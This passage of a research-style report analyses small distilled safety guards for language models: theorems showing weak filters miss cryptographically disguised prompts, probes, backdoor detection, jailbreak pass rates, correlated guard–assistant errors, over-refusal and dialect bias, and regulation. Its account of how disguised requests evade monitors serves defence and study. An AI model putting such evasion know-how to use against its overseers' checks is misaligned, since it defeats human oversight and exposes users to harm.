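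The worst failures seem to come mainly from the training data. Model size matters less, though its effect grows on harder material, and there is no good evidence that distillation makes a guard worse than ordinary training. Even the large guards in *TRACE* failed on unfamiliar material. With one kind of disguised prompt, F1 on the assistants' reasoning fell to 39% for the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard and to 15% for the largest PolyGuard. A developer whose small guard misses too much should usually add training examples from the setting where it fails before trying a larger model.

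## Whether a guard weaker than its model can be reliable

Better training data can fix many of a small guard's failures, but it can't give the guard more computation. Some researchers argue that certain failures will therefore remain however the guard is trained, because an assistant can work out the meaning of a text that its guard has too little computation to understand.

### The argument from unequal computation

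The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The guard computes far less than the model it protects.
2. Some texts reveal their meaning only after more computation than the guard can do.
3. The model can do that computation and will act on the result.
4. Therefore, some harmful requests will look harmless to the guard.

Premise 1 is usually true, because people use small guards to save computation. Suppose a guard with 1 billion parameters reads a 200-token prompt and gives its verdict immediately. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 400 billion operations. An assistant with 100 billion parameters that reads the same prompt and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 2,600 times as many. Its size accounts for a factor of 100 and its reasoning for a factor of 26, so even a guard as large as the assistant would use far less computation if it answered immediately.

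This gap also limits distillation. A teacher may reason at length before reaching its verdict, but a student that only outputs a score has to reproduce that verdict in a single pass. Training on more labels may help the student recognise surface features of texts that require long reasoning, but it doesn't give the student the extra computation the teacher used to judge them.

Premise 1 is false if the operator uses a guard as powerful as the model, or lets the guard compute for longer on difficult inputs. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that extra computation after an input arrives can make a defence stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. Their proof uses a task they constructed, so it doesn't show how much a real guard would gain. A cascade doesn't help with hidden requests that look ordinary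 to the small guard, because the larger guard never receives them.

Premise 2 is plausible, because cryptographers have designed puzzles that seem to require a long calculation. It would be false if every such puzzle had a shortcut. But a guard can also miss a disguised request for reasons unrelated to computation. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for such misses in two guards, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. They trained a probe to recognise harmful content in each guard's activations on plain text, then applied it to disguised versions of 100 harmful prompts. With one light disguise, the probe found harmful content in 8 prompts that one guard had passed and 7 that the other had passed. More training could probably fix these misses, since the information had already reached the guard's activations. With heavier disguises, they couldn't tell whether the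 guards had understood the prompts, so nobody knows how many real misses come from a lack of computation.

Premise 3 fails if the assistant can't recover the hidden request, or recovers it and refuses. A disguise can also make the attack less effective. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that some advanced attacks evaded filters but performed worse overall.

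The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the guard accepts texts it can't understand. A guard that refused all such texts would not be fooled this way, but it would turn away many harmless users.

### The theorems on input and output filters

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a theorem about input filters. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a long, preset number of steps to solve, and extra processors don't speed up the solving. Nobody has proved that they exist, but decades of experience in cryptography support the assumption. A large quantum computer would break the particular puzzle used in the proof. Other puzzles might survive, but Ball and colleagues have not shown that their theorem holds with them.

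The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such source, there exist a model and a way of writing harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully, but that look the same as the innocent prompts to any filter that runs much faster than the model. Refusing strange-looking text doesn't help, because the harmful prompts look ordinary to the filter. The model also behaves normally on nearly all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem.

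"Much faster" here means that if the model takes about t steps per token, the filter takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were 10¹², the limit would be a million steps. A filter with a hundredth of the model's computation would take 10¹⁰ steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. The theorem rules out filters that are far weaker than the model but leaves open what a moderately weaker one can do. It therefore doesn't establish Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability.

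The theorem also proves only that a vulnerable model exists. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course, that it doesn't show that any deployed model is vulnerable, because the proof constructs a special model for the purpose. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, would need a filter that works for every model. One counterexample is enough to rule out such a filter. A company guarding a single model it trained itself needs its filter to work only for that model.

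The filters in the theorem can query the model during their training, but they have no access to its weights or activations. The title of the paper's first version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), is broader than the theorem supports, because the theorem doesn't rule out a separate judge that is as powerful as the model or can inspect its internals. The "always" in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is also too strong.

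Ball and colleagues prove two further versions that cover any filter with a realistic running time, including filters slower than the model. In one, the model shares a secret key with the attacker. In the other, the model has a public key that the attacker uses. The filter fails in both because it lacks a key, so a larger guard would do no better.

Ball and colleagues' separate theorem on output filters isn't specifically about guards that use less compute than the model either. According to the theorem, for any model there exist a similar model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the new model's harmful answers from the original's ordinary ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But measuring the harm must take far more computation than the filter can do. They give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company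 away from certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to see in the answer. The theorem also concerns only the answers, so an exchange classifier could still refuse if the prompt were openly harmful.

### Policies that no guard can enforce exactly

A different kind of limit applies to guards of any size. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, published on 5 November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly classifies any text as forbidden or permitted. They prove that, for a model that can produce every possible text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

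If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. For any text, one can search through the model's prompts and random choices until the model produces that text. The search always ends because the model can produce every text. The guard's verdict then determines whether the policy forbids the text, so the policy is decidable.

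Many policies about meaning or effects are undecidable. Imagine a program that runs a calculation and deletes the user's files only if the calculation finishes. To judge the program, a guard must know whether the calculation will ever finish, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. The result depends on exactly what the policy forbids:

| What the policy forbids | Is exact enforcement possible? |
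|---|---|
| Any phrase on a fixed list | Yes |
| Any program that would ever perform a harmful action | No |
| The same, if every program stops within a known number of steps | Yes, by running the program |
| A listed action, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it | Yes |
| Delivering a text that an undecidable policy forbids | No |

For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. This holds for guards of any size. The theorem on input filters, by contrast, doesn't rule out that a slower guard would succeed.

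Real models have a maximum output length, however, so they can produce only finitely many texts, and the decidability theorem no longer applies. A complete list of the forbidden texts would be an exact guard, but nobody could write it, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different replies of 100 tokens. The practical obstacle is therefore the computing resources an exact guard would need, which the theorem doesn't address.

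The theorem also doesn't imply that guards make many errors. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts less than 1% of the time, or less than any other chosen rate. Such a guard could pass a long list of common permitted texts and block everything else. The theorem doesn't provide a general method for finding that list.

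### Using the model's own computation

Ball and colleagues' theorems don't cover probes, because a probe reads the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calls external guards the best option for an operator without access to the model's internals, but points out that they miss the information in the activations. A probe doesn't have to recover a hidden request itself, but it does have to keep reading the activations while the model works, because they may not represent the request until the model has reasoned about it.

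Access to the internals still doesn't guarantee detection. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a related problem in which an attacker alters a program so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input. A defender who can inspect the whole program then receives an input and must say whether it triggers the misbehaviour. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method works for every program.

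For some kinds of program, a method that takes very little computation works. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only has to count the questions each input goes through. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing more than 20 questions. A change that affects very few inputs usually needs a longer path, so an unusually long path is a warning sign. How much access helps therefore depends on how a model organises its computation.

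Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their worst case, although a trained model could still be hard to interpret in a looser sense. Probes are therefore a good answer to the claim that every guard that uses little compute must miss what the model detects. But nobody has proved that a probe will detect every harmful request that the model detects.

### Waiting for the reply

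An output filter or exchange classifier checks the model's reply, so it can recognise readable instructions for making a weapon even if it can't decode the hidden request that produced them. For chat assistants, this is the strongest objection to the argument that a weaker guard can't be reliable, because a harmful reply usually has to be understandable to be useful. In Anthropic's tests, exchange classifiers had a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities than separate filters, which is consistent with this objection.

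The objection is weaker when the reply is also disguised or its harmful consequences are hard to predict. A guard also gives little protection if it sees only the final reply of an agent that has already sent a payment. *Safety Beyond the Interface* similarly notes that a prompt injection may have succeeded before a filter checks the response. An agent's guard should therefore check each action before the agent takes it.

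### Refusing what the guard can't read

A guard could also refuse any text it doesn't understand. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe an earlier defence of this kind, in which a classifier may answer "I don't know". For each new input, the defender looks for two classifiers that agree on all the training examples but disagree on this input. If such a pair exists, the training examples don't settle the answer, and the defence abstains. It rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, and when it does answer, it is very likely to be right. The guarantee holds only if the classifier could learn the correct rule. Each check also requires the equivalent of two training runs, which is far too much computation for a guard that checks every message.

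A guard that used less computation would have to rely on a rough test of whether it understands a text, which would also flag harmless text such as unusual code, scientific data or a language the guard handles poorly. If 1% of harmless messages failed the test, the guard would refuse about 10,000 in a million, compared with about 500 for Anthropic's final system. Sending the flagged messages to a larger guard would avoid most of these refusals but take more computation.

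Zhang and colleagues found little sign that the two guards they tested already block text they can't read. The guards rarely blocked a disguised prompt unless the probe had also found harmful content in it, though the team couldn't measure this for the heavier disguises. Developers could therefore improve guards somewhat by training them to escalate unreadable text. This would work against disguises that ordinary users seldom need, but not in Ball and colleagues' worst case, where harmful prompts look the same as ordinary users' prompts.

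### Worst cases and failure rates

Operators can't learn from a worst-case theorem how often a guard will fail. Xin and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak and found that nearly all of them could be detected by at least one filter. An operator who runs only one filter gets less protection than this suggests. With Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, between 15% and 37% of attempts got past the average filter at both input and output, depending on the attack. These figures include attempts that drew no harmful reply, so they overstate how many attacks succeeded.

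*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters were given more computation, but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a general limit, because both the filters and the measure of harm relied largely on keywords. Better filters might have lowered the rate further.

A low average error rate can also be misleading when attackers choose their inputs. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound:

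expected loss per use ≥ α · σ · λ

Here α is the probability that an attacker is using the system, σ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum harm such an output causes. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a billion uses produce about ten successful attacks. The guard's accuracy on ordinary messages doesn't appear in the formula.

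### What an operator can still guarantee

An operator can guarantee that software will enforce some narrow rules without exception. For example, software that controls every outgoing payment can stop all payments above a set amount. This needs no judgement about meaning, so even a simple program can do it. The guarantee fails if the agent has another way to send money.

Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for rules about meaning, given a particular pattern of use and kind of attacker. Testing can support such a claim. If testers make 10,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.03%. The figure doesn't cover an attacker who finds a new method, so the operator has to keep testing and recalculate as attacks change.

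## What oversight and ethical roles a small guard can hold

Whether a guard's error rate is acceptable depends on what the software does with a flag. A guard that is too unreliable to block messages may still be useful for choosing which ones people should review.

### Four roles

| Role | What happens to flagged text | What the role demands | How well a distilled guard fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | The software blocks it | Very few false positives and few misses | Poorly alone, better with a second check |
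| Sorter | A person or a larger model reviews it | High recall and a good ranking of cases | Well |
| Record-keeper | The software stores it for audit | Scores that stay comparable over time | Well, if the operator also records the guard's version |
| Adviser | The user or agent gets a warning and can continue | Few false alarms and specific warnings | Only for narrow categories |

An operator can give one guard several roles by setting several thresholds, for example logging everything above 0.3, reviewing everything above 0.6 and blocking everything above 0.95.

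A gatekeeper's mistakes reach the user before anyone can correct them. The 0.5-billion-parameter student of Llama Guard 3 missed 29% of harmful prompts and its teacher did little better, so neither should be the only gatekeeper for serious harms. A distilled guard can reasonably block text on its own where a mistake does little harm, such as when hiding insults in a game chat, where the sender can rephrase a message blocked by mistake.

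OpenAI's guide to its moderation service tells developers to treat scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that an assistant's refusal can trigger a flag if the refusal discusses the harmful content. An operator who automatically suspended accounts over flags could therefore punish a user for a conversation that the assistant handled correctly.

Sorting cases for human review suits a small guard best, since a false positive takes up only some of the reviewer's time. A team that can read 500 cases a day can review the 500 with the highest scores and doesn't need a threshold. The guard then has to rank cases well, but its confidence doesn't have to be accurate. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists a Google service that prioritizes images and videos for review in this way. Reviewers should also read a random sample of low-scoring cases, because otherwise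 they will never see what the guard misses.

Record-keeping mainly requires consistency. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that developers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate. A jump in flags could come from a new model rather than a change in users' behaviour. A small guard on the operator's own servers changes only when the operator updates it. The operator should still store the guard's version, policy and threshold with every score, and mark a message as unchecked if the guard failed to run.

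An adviser must be right often enough that people keep reading its warnings. A guard that outputs only a score can't explain what is wrong, so the operator has to write a message for each category in advance. ChatGPT's new warnings about child sexual abuse material explain the consequences and direct people to help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). But OpenAI also deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, which makes the system a gatekeeper too.

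### A guard with documented limits

OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card covers the classifier's intended uses, known limitations and performance by demographic group. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

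The classifier mainly sorts images for review, because organisations can get access only if they are able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains these conditions. ROOST makes free safety software and added the classifier to its review tool at launch.

In OpenAI's evaluation on user uploads, the new classifier found about as many abusive images as the company's existing tool while flagging an estimated 48% fewer images overall. Reviewers therefore have roughly half as many images to check, and each flag is about twice as likely to be correct (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9). At one early partner, fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, so even these flags still need human review.

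According to the card, the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The card also reports a large racial gap, which *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses in detail. The classifier caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups. If real images resemble the test set, reviewers who see only flagged images will miss a larger share of the abuse of Black children than of other children.

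Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI deserves credit for revealing the gap, because no other maker of such classifiers publishes a model card, and the others' classifiers could be worse. At least one of the researchers works with ROOST, a partner in the launch. Their argument is still sound, because an operator who knows about the gap can plan extra checks, and an overall accuracy figure would have hidden it.

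### Whether a guard can be an ethical judge

Some designers have wanted a separate component to judge whether a system's actions are ethical, which is more than any of the four roles requires. In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sat between the robot's controller and its weapons and checked every use of force in advance.

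The governor applied explicit rules, each with a logical form, a description in plain English and a record of its origin, such as the laws of war. One rule prohibited attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. The governor allowed force only if no rule prohibited the action and at least one rule required it. It then searched for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage. If it stopped an action, it reported which rules the action had failed to satisfy. Arkin told Robohub that the design should generalise beyond the military and that the team had developed a version for health care.

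A distilled guard contains no such list of rules. When it flags a message, it applies a judgement that the people who wrote the policy and the teacher made earlier about other messages. That judgement may be good, but the operator can't find the rule behind it.

The governor had a different weakness, which was that its rules depended on the facts the robot supplied. Arkin's team assumed that the robot could accurately identify its targets. Language systems have the same difficulty, because even a simple rule against helping poisoners is hard to apply without knowing who they are. An operator can combine the two designs by using a guard to estimate a narrow fact, such as whether a message asks for a lethal dose, and a written rule to choose the response. People can then correct the guard's errors and the rule's errors separately.

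Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant the same question: "How much morphine would kill an adult who has never taken opioids?" Of these, 985 are nurses, students, novelists or curious people, 12 are considering suicide, and 3 want to hurt someone. An input filter that reads only this message gives all 1,000 the same score, so any threshold blocks everyone or no one. A larger guard or better training wouldn't help the filter tell them apart, because the texts are identical.

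More context would help tell some of these people apart. Earlier messages might concern a patient's infusion pump, or the operator might run a service for hospital staff. But someone still has to decide how many nurses the system may turn away to prevent one death. People who write a fixed policy make that choice in advance for everyone, and they can't foresee every combination of circumstances.

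The assistant can also respond in ways the guard can't, such as by asking why the user wants to know, explaining safe dosing and the signs of an overdose without giving a lethal figure, or suggesting a crisis line. A guard can help by recognising that the question needs this care. It can apply a settled judgement to many messages, but someone else has to make that judgement and handle the cases it doesn't fit.

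### Responsibility, reasons and appeals

Several parties shape a distilled guard's policy, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong refusal. For the models distilled from Llama Guard 3, Meta wrote the original policy, da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected some of the labels, and an operator would choose the final threshold.

The choice of teacher also affects which content a small guard flags, because a student would inherit its teacher's priorities. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guards of about 8 billion parameters on 257,210 web sentences that four older filters had passed. More than two thirds of Llama Guard 3's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy. Three quarters of the flags from MD-Judge, an academic guard, concerned toxicity and how a text represents groups of people. Qwen3Guard put 22.8%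 of its flags in a category for politically sensitive topics.

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes the policy, so it is clearer who is responsible for the rules. Operators should publish the policy and say who can change it, whatever guard they use.

Blocked users often learn little about why they were blocked. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, notes that guards were historically visible only through unexplained refusals. If a guard scores each category separately, the operator can at least tell the user which rule the message seemed to break. Any appeal should go to a person or a different model, because the same guard will normally give the same text the same score. ROOST's review tool records each decision and supports appeals.

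A large service cannot realistically have people review every blocked message. At Anthropic's rate of 500 refusals per million exchanges, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 a day. An operator could let users report a mistaken block with one click, and reserve full appeals for suspensions and repeated blocks.

A guard that writes out its reasoning gives a reviewer more to check than one that only outputs a score. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) studied how general language models classify hate speech. One model, MiniMax, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. In its explanations, it often acknowledged the quotation but penalised the quoted words anyway. A reviewer who reads these explanations can see that the policy needs a clearer exception for quotations.

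The explanation may still not describe how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI trained its internal Safety Reasoner by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, which doesn't ensure that the accompanying explanations are accurate. A tester can check by changing the fact the explanation relies on and running the guard again. If the verdict stays the same, that fact probably wasn't decisive.

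Reasoning also can't supply facts the guard doesn't have. Pakzad tested text-only guards on advice for refugees and found that they often approved replies they could not verify, such as referrals to organisations that might not exist. When given tools such as web search, the guards reached the same verdict 90% of the time in a session with 35 participants, although a search sometimes found an error the guard had missed. Written reasoning is therefore more useful to an operator for investigating a verdict than as a reason to trust it.

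### Who bears the errors

A guard with a low false positive rate overall can still have a high one for some of its users. Part of the cause is biased labels, and a student can inherit that bias from its teacher. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were in African American English. Human annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect.

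Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured the effect of dialect on filters for image generators. A language model rewrote 2,400 harmless requests and 2,216 harmful ones from standard American English into five other varieties. One filter, built on the small language model DistilBERT, had these false positive rates:

| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% |
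| Chicano | 43.8% |
| African American | 32.4% |
| Indian | 15.7% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% |

Random typing errors that altered the text by a similar amount didn't have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to features of the dialects. The machine-written versions may exaggerate how people write, although translating them back showed that their meaning had barely changed. By contrast, OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless requests but missed most harmful ones, catching 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

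Kim and colleagues removed the DistilBERT filter's dialect gap by retraining it with equal exposure to each variety. That suggests the training data caused most of the gap, and a developer distilling a guard could balance the examples the same way. None of these studies compared a teacher with its student, so they don't show whether distillation widens such gaps.

The subject of a text also affects how often guards flag it. In a separate set of web sentences studied by Stranisci and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of those that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the rates were 68.3% and 43.6%. Every sentence in this set had already been flagged by at least one older filter, so the rates for ordinary text would probably be much lower.

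Some of the sentences may have been harmful, so these figures are also not false positive rates. Two students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard had flagged. But the researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed about them, and they asked the students whether to remove the sentences from training data, not whether a chatbot should refuse them.

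Llama Guard 3 also flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. This difference doesn't show that the guard is biased against the region, because many of those sentences may have been sexual text. 99.3% of them also triggered a filter that searches for sexual words.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* gives another reason to examine the test items. GLM, a general model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 mistakes about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test included such statements for only some groups. The other five mistakes amount to about 4% of the statements about Black people, close to the highest rate for any other group. The eight mistakes still matter to people who use slurs this way,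 but the remedy is to teach the guard about reclaimed slurs.

A low false positive rate can also make a guard look fairer than it is. A guard that flags nothing in a language it can't read has a false positive rate of zero there, but it offers no protection. Sabadin and colleagues therefore tested whether five systems, including two current multilingual guards, could separate harmful texts from similar harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew. Operators should report both false positives and false negatives for each group of users.

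Developers can reduce some of these biases with synthetic examples. For an earlier version of its moderation model, OpenAI created pairs of examples that applied the same insult to a group of people, which is hateful, and to an object, which is harmless. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that 69,000 synthetic examples raised AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says this reduced the bias "to some degree" but acknowledges that some may remain.

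### Privacy and control

A guard small enough to run on a phone can check messages without sending them to a company's server. This privacy is especially useful for conversations about health, sex or politics. It is lost if the software reports each flag, because the reports would reveal which users had discussed forbidden subjects.

In 2021, Apple planned to have iPhones compare photos with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to its cloud service. Critics warned that governments could make Apple search for other images, and the company abandoned the plan in 2022. A guard model would be easier to misuse this way, because it can recognise a whole subject without a list of known images, and nobody can read its parameters to find out what it flags. An authority that wanted to suppress criticism could train a teacher model to follow its policy, distil a guard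 from that teacher, and install the guard on every phone.

Whether a guard on the device protects the user depends on who controls it. It helps if the user can read the policy, see when the guard flags something and confirm that the software sends no data off the device. An employer or government that controls the guard might not allow any of this.

Keeping records creates another risk, because a log of flagged conversations gathers the most sensitive text in one place. If the operator stores only the scores, an auditor can't tell whether the guard was right. As a compromise, the operator can keep the text of a small random sample for a short time and limit who can read it.

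### Guards and assistants from different makers

A guard from another company may catch more of the assistant's mistakes, because it may have different training data and a different policy, and its maker has less reason to overlook the assistant's faults. But models from different companies can still fail on the same cases.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity. They started from a measure called error consistency:

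k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose an assistant and its guard each handle 90% of attacks correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of attacks, and both would fail on 1%. If they instead agree on 94%, k is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.67, and both fail on 7% of attacks. The guard then catches only 3 of every 10 attacks that get past the assistant, whereas an independent guard with the same accuracy would catch 9.

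Goel and colleagues extended this measure to include the models' probabilities and to distinguish different wrong answers, and applied it to 130 language models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the team accounted for accuracy.

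These experiments used general models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often guards and assistants fail together. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier. Still, buying a guard from another company doesn't guarantee independence. Distillation can reduce independence further, because guards from different companies may share a teacher.

Guards can also disagree because their policies differ. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement among their three guards, from three continents, using Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3's many flags for privacy and intellectual property probably explain some of its lower agreement, and they wouldn't help an operator whose main worry is weapons.

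A different source of information can matter more for independence than a different maker, as the low correlation between Anthropic's own probe and text classifier suggests. An operator can measure independence directly by collecting attacks that got past the assistant and checking what share the guard catches. If this share is much lower than the guard's usual recall, the two models have similar weaknesses.

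### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also know that people tend to rely too much on automated results. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. A guard can help the overseers by sorting, keeping records or advising, but it can't replace them, because Article 14 requires oversight by people.

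These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until August 2028 for some products. Most ordinary chatbots are not high-risk under the Act.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, its possible safety measures include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs. Under the code, safety measures should also withstand deliberate attacks, so a guard's good score on ordinary messages wouldn't be enough.

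Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives people more help with unexplained decisions. A service that removes content it hosts for a user must give reasons and say whether it used automation. Online platforms must also offer a complaints process that isn't fully automated. These rules address posts and accounts, but it is less clear how far they cover a chatbot's refusal to answer.

In the United States, the clearest legal duties are narrow. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. A guard could be part of that procedure, but the law doesn't require one.

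China's rules are more specific about filtering. Measures from 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to stop illegal output when they find it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Technical requirements from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, call for a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. They also require a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The forbidden questions cover subjects such as subverting state power, so a guard built to pass this test would enforce political censorship along with other content rules.
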